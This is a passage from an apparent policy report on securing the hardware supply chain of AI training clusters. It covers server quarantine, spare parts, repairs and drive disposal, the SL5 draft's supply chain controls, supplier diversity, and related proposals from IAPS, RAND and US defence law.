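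These terms do little if they bind only the company that signed the contract. Server 417's maker may buy boards from an assembler, who buys flash chips from a distributor. The laboratory has no contract with the distributor and can't demand to know where the chips came from. The SL5 draft therefore requires the main contractor to pass its security terms down to subcontractors, and calls for checks on fourth- and fifth-level suppliers. A very large customer might manage this, but a start-up buying 20 servers would have trouble getting a chipmaker to change its own terms, let alone its suppliers'.

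### Arrival and acceptance

Server 417 goes first to a locked room with no connection to the training network. Staff compare the seals and photographs with the shipping record, then switch the server on, scan its parts and check its attestation. They send a few servers from the batch for closer inspection.

Quarantining new servers costs money, though perhaps less than buyers fear. At $550,000 each, 1,250 servers cost about $688 million. If they last four years, they lose around $470,000 in value per day, so a week in quarantine costs about $3.3 million, or 0.5 percent of the purchase price. The delay may matter more than the lost value if the laboratory is racing to finish a model. The laboratory can shorten the delay by accepting servers in batches, so that technicians install one batch while security staff check the next.

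Most failed checks have innocent causes. For example, a scan may find a different network card from the one on the server's signed parts list because the factory ran out of the listed model. Staff can keep the server isolated while they ask the manufacturer, using contact details they already had, to confirm the change and sign a corrected list. Meanwhile, they can check the other servers in the shipment for the same card.

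If the maker can't explain the card, sending the server straight back would be a mistake, because the laboratory would lose the evidence. Under NIST's control on counterfeits, an organisation can report a fake part to its source, to its own staff or to an outside body such as CISA. Reporting it only to the seller could warn the counterfeiter.

At installation, technicians record each accelerator's identity and the server and rack that hold it, which makes a later swap detectable. In an SL5 facility, anyone without the highest internal clearance would need an escort in areas that hold protected models, and even cleared staff would work in pairs. These rules would also apply to the manufacturer's repair engineers.

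### Repairs bring in new parts

Initial inspection covers a shrinking share of the cluster, because spare parts arrive throughout the cluster's life. As noted earlier, hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, though many failures need only a restart. But even if a cluster of 10,000 accelerators replaces just one a day at random, about 14 percent of the accelerators in use after four years will have arrived as spares. Replacement cables, transceivers, drives and power supplies add many more spare parts.

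Spares are also good targets for an attacker. A replacement part often arrives alone, for a machine that staff want running again the same day, so it may be checked less thoroughly than an original order of thousands of similar units, which may go through weeks of checks. An intruder who can make a chosen part fail may also be able to control when the laboratory needs a new one. There is no known case of this in an AI cluster, but it would require no more access than attackers gained in earlier attacks on management controllers.

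Buying spares in advance removes much of the time pressure. The laboratory can inspect them with the original order, lock them away and let a technician pick one at random. At roughly $69,000 per accelerator and one spare used a day, a four-year supply would cost about $100 million and would age in storage. A 60-day supply seems a much better bargain, since it would cost about $4 million and leave two months to inspect each new delivery before anyone needs it.

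After a repair, server 417 goes through a shorter version of acceptance. Staff record the old and new parts, update the parts list and repeat the attestation. A server that has been to an outside depot needs the full quarantine again. NIST's inspection control specifically covers equipment that has left an organisation's control.

Vendors sometimes diagnose faults through a remote connection, and WilmerHale lists vendor connections among the routes a foreign adversary might use to get in. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so a vendor's engineer would have to visit or talk the laboratory's staff through the repair. This makes repairs slower and probably more expensive.

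The hardest decisions come when a server in use fails a check. Foundation for American Innovation researchers point out that lost computing time complicates any decision to contain an incident. Taking server 417 out of service for a day wastes less than $400 of its purchase price, provided another server can take its place. Stopping all 1,250 servers for a day wastes about $470,000, before counting electricity, staff and delay. With a few inspected servers on standby, staff can isolate a suspicious machine first and investigate afterwards. They still need to agree in advance on a rule for when to stop the whole run.

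### What failed parts take with them

Drives are the most obvious danger, because a failed drive may contain a checkpoint and may no longer respond to an erase command. Encryption solves most of this problem if the laboratory turns it on before first using the drive. Destroying every copy of the key then makes the data unreadable, even on a broken drive. If the broken drive holds the only copy of the key, though, nobody can confirm that the key has been erased.

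Other parts hold less data, but some of it is valuable. A management controller may store administrators' passwords in flash memory, and a network card may store encryption keys. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, so a returned accelerator is unlikely to contain the weights. However, its root of trust permanently stores its identity key.

Keeping every failed part would be the safest policy, but it is expensive. If a manufacturer replaces failed accelerators free of charge only when the customer returns the old ones, a laboratory that has one fail each day and keeps them all would pay about $25 million a year for replacements. Keeping failed drives would cost far less and would prevent the most serious leak. A sensible compromise is to destroy drives on site and return accelerators after removing them from the cluster's list of trusted devices.

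A laboratory can easily forget to remove retired machines from the list of hardware its systems accept. The identity key in a retired accelerator or processor still works, and its certificate may still be valid. Someone who bought the machine second-hand could try to extract the key and use it to impersonate a server that the laboratory's systems still accept. The same risk applies to machines that the laboratory sells, lends or moves to a less secure site.

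Before resale, the owner also has to erase the drives, reload the firmware and remove its own passwords. The new buyer should not rely on any of this and should restart the security process from quarantine. Sellers of restricted accelerators have another reason to record who the buyer is, because US export controls still apply to used chips.

Someone other than the recycler needs to witness the destruction, because a recycler's certificate is only the recycler's own claim. Staff have to read each device's identity while it still works, or match a dead device to its repair record, because nobody can identify a server after it has been shredded. Counting boxes and labels is not enough, as the replicas in the Supermicro smuggling case show. If 50 servers leave for the shredder and the witness can account for only 49, the laboratory has to assume that someone took the missing one.

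### The SL5 draft's supply chain controls

Thiergart and colleagues built the draft on NIST's general catalogue of security controls and added guidance for AI. Its supply chain chapter has nine controls:

| Control | Main requirement | Guidance specific to AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before acceptance | Test a sample of accelerators | Check memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware |
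| Tamper protection | Detect and respond to physical attacks | Protect every part of the accelerator that handles unencrypted data |
| Protection during development | Use anti-tamper methods from design to integration | Chipmakers apply them to accelerators |
| Inspection | Inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards | None; follow SP 800-161 |
| Authentic components | Keep lists of approved sellers and manufacturers | None; follow SP 800-161 |
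| Diverse suppliers | Avoid relying on one source where feasible | None; follow SP 800-161 |
| Terms for subcontractors | Pass security requirements down the chain | None; follow SP 800-161 |
| Supplier reviews | Assess every supplier continuously | None; follow SP 800-161 |
| Supplier inventory | Record suppliers, products and risk levels | None; follow SP 800-161 |

SP 800-161 is NIST's guide to managing supply chain risks in any organisation's computer systems. Six of the nine controls refer to it and add a sentence or so of general advice. Four other controls in the draft do the same for developers' tests, designs, custom-made parts and staff screening.

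Relying on an established guide is reasonable. Many companies already know it, and some US government purchases require it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). But a general guide leaves the difficult choices to the laboratory. The inspection control lists X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, but doesn't specify how often to inspect, how many units to sample or how to get a trusted accelerator for comparison. As the previous section showed, those details largely determine whether an inspection finds anything.

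The approved lists are more practical. When a switch fails and the usual seller has none in stock, the list stops a hurried buyer from ordering one from an unknown broker, though the laboratory then has to wait longer for a replacement. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the Trusted Foundry program, a US government scheme for approved chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only with a government contract.

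Version 0.1 gives repair and disposal very little attention. It leaves out the control for disposing of components and the whole family of maintenance controls in NIST's catalogue. Its guidance on anti-tamper methods covers design, manufacturing and integration, although the NIST text directly above it also covers maintenance and disposal. Thiergart and colleagues explain that they started with requirements that take years to prepare, and that laboratories will need many other controls from existing high-security rules. A repair procedure can wait longer than a chip design, but the laboratory agrees to warranty terms when it buys the hardware, so those can't wait as long.

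### Testing supplier diversity on accelerators

Very few firms make accelerators fit for training a leading model. Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google largely depend on the same foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, so two brands may come from the same factory. Moving a training run to a second brand also means rewriting and retuning software. The SL5 draft allows for these limits by calling for diversity only "where feasible" and for other protections where the market prevents it.

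Using more than one supplier might not help even if it were easy. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of compromising each supplier. A laboratory with one supplier has a 10 percent chance of receiving compromised accelerators. With two suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 19 percent, while the chance that both are falls to 1 percent.

Buying accelerators from a second supplier can make theft easier but sabotage harder. A thief may need to compromise only one brand, if its accelerators handle enough of the weights. Against sabotage, the laboratory can compare results between the two brands and carry on with the clean one. The pair of encryption devices described earlier avoids this trade-off because an attacker must defeat both to read the data, whereas accelerators usually work side by side and each one sees unencrypted data.

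Using more than one supplier makes more sense for parts that many companies produce, such as cables, transceivers and power supplies. A laboratory can keep a second supplier for these and switch quickly if the first becomes suspect. Every extra supplier needs vetting, so two well-known ones are probably better than ten.

### Other proposals and where they stand

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the institute IAPS, recommends that governments identify which important data centre components come from China and move their production to more trusted places. It argues that this dependence gives China a way to tamper with equipment and to cut off supplies. The US Commerce Department would identify the components. It could then discourage the use of Chinese parts through its rules on foreign technology and through the export licences that data centres abroad need for American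 chips.

Mapping components costs little compared with a data centre and would help whichever policy followed. Replacing the parts could raise prices and delay construction, and IAPS concedes that products from other countries may be vulnerable too. Wiley Rein says US agencies are banning certain foreign-made data centre equipment, for instance through a list kept by the Federal Communications Commission. These measures are narrower than the full component map IAPS proposes.

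IAPS also called for a security standard for AI data centres. RAND has since developed one for SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The agenda for NIST (2026), a workshop held on 22 and 23 July, lists a RAND talk on this standard, as well as talks on SL5 and on a standard framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SL3 is a more realistic target than SL5 for most companies. An SL3 standard would presumably focus more on theft, counterfeits and dishonest technicians than on trojans from a foundry, because the attackers it is meant to stop have at most $1 million to spend.

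The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre hardware, has a narrower security review programme, in which approved outside firms examine a vendor's firmware and publish a summary. Such a review could catch a mistake like AMI's login flaw, but it applies only to the version reviewed and can't reveal a change to the circuit. The vendor does most of the work, and one review can serve every customer.

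Section 1513 of the US defence policy law for fiscal 2026 could eventually make some protections compulsory. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the law was enacted on 18 December 2025, and the Defense Department must weigh the security requirements against their costs. The law firm Freshfields says the department's framework must cover cybersecurity and physical security. The framework will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under defence contracts, so a laboratory with no such contract could ignore it.

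Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that the law requires a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the requirements themselves. No finished framework appears to be public. CMMC, the cybersecurity certification for defence contractors, began with the defence law for fiscal 2020 and came into force only recently. A similar delay would push the AI requirements into the early 2030s.

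| Proposal | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 supply chain controls | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Custom chip features, inspections, slower repairs |
| IAPS on Chinese components | Recommendation; some separate bans exist | New suppliers, possible delays |
| RAND's SL3 standard | RAND presented it in July 2026 | Depends on its final requirements |
| Open Compute Project reviews | Voluntary industry programme | Vendors' time and reviewers' fees |
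| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025; framework pending | Compliance work for defence contractors |

Another RAND report outlines three ways to enforce AI security standards: the government could regulate developers of high-risk models, authorise developers whose models it uses, or leave certification to an industry group. A fourth option is self-regulation, with the government sharing intelligence and expertise. Section 1513 is closest to the second option, since it uses the government's power as a customer. One reason to doubt self-regulation, according to IAPS, is that a company doesn't bear all the harm a breach does to society, so it will probably spend too little on preventing one.

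Laboratories publish very little about how they check their own hardware. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft, but say that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply agreement with everything in the draft. The Foundation for American Innovation report says that laboratories and operators currently have to treat training clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

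### Start now, or fix other weaknesses first?

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to start years before they need SL5, because chipmakers can't add a root of trust to a finished chip and builders can't easily add shielding to a finished hall. They want a laboratory to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slow work is already done. RAND similarly called in 2024 for investment to start at once, and IAPS adds that building security in from the beginning is simpler and cheaper.

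Several writers argue the other side, though they don't oppose supply chain security as such. They argue that laboratories have less leverage over vendors because there are so few of them. Hardware also has a short life, so an expensive check may protect a machine that the owner will scrap in four years. And attackers have easier routes than the supply chain. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

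The last objection is strong for a laboratory that has to choose between securing its hardware and closing easier routes of attack. X-raying network cards won't help much if an outsider can reach the model through a contractor's account. But the same report puts today's laboratories well below SL5, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, they won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. If that is right, waiting until the easier routes are closed would leave no time to design new chips.

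Short hardware lives limit how long a bad server stays in use, but they don't shorten the wait for a better one. If a chip takes three years from design to delivery, a feature that a laboratory requests in late 2026 arrives in late 2029, at the end of the SL5 target period. Frequent replacement also means more deliveries to check and more old machines to dispose of.

The shortage of vendors is the hardest problem, because a single laboratory can't solve it. Several laboratories would have more influence if they asked for the same features, and so would a government that required them in its contracts. In the meantime, many of the measures that protect server 417 don't need a chipmaker's cooperation. A laboratory can keep custody records, hold a stock of inspected spares and destroy its own failed drives for a tiny fraction of the cluster's price. These measures work against ordinary thieves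 and dishonest contractors as well as spies.
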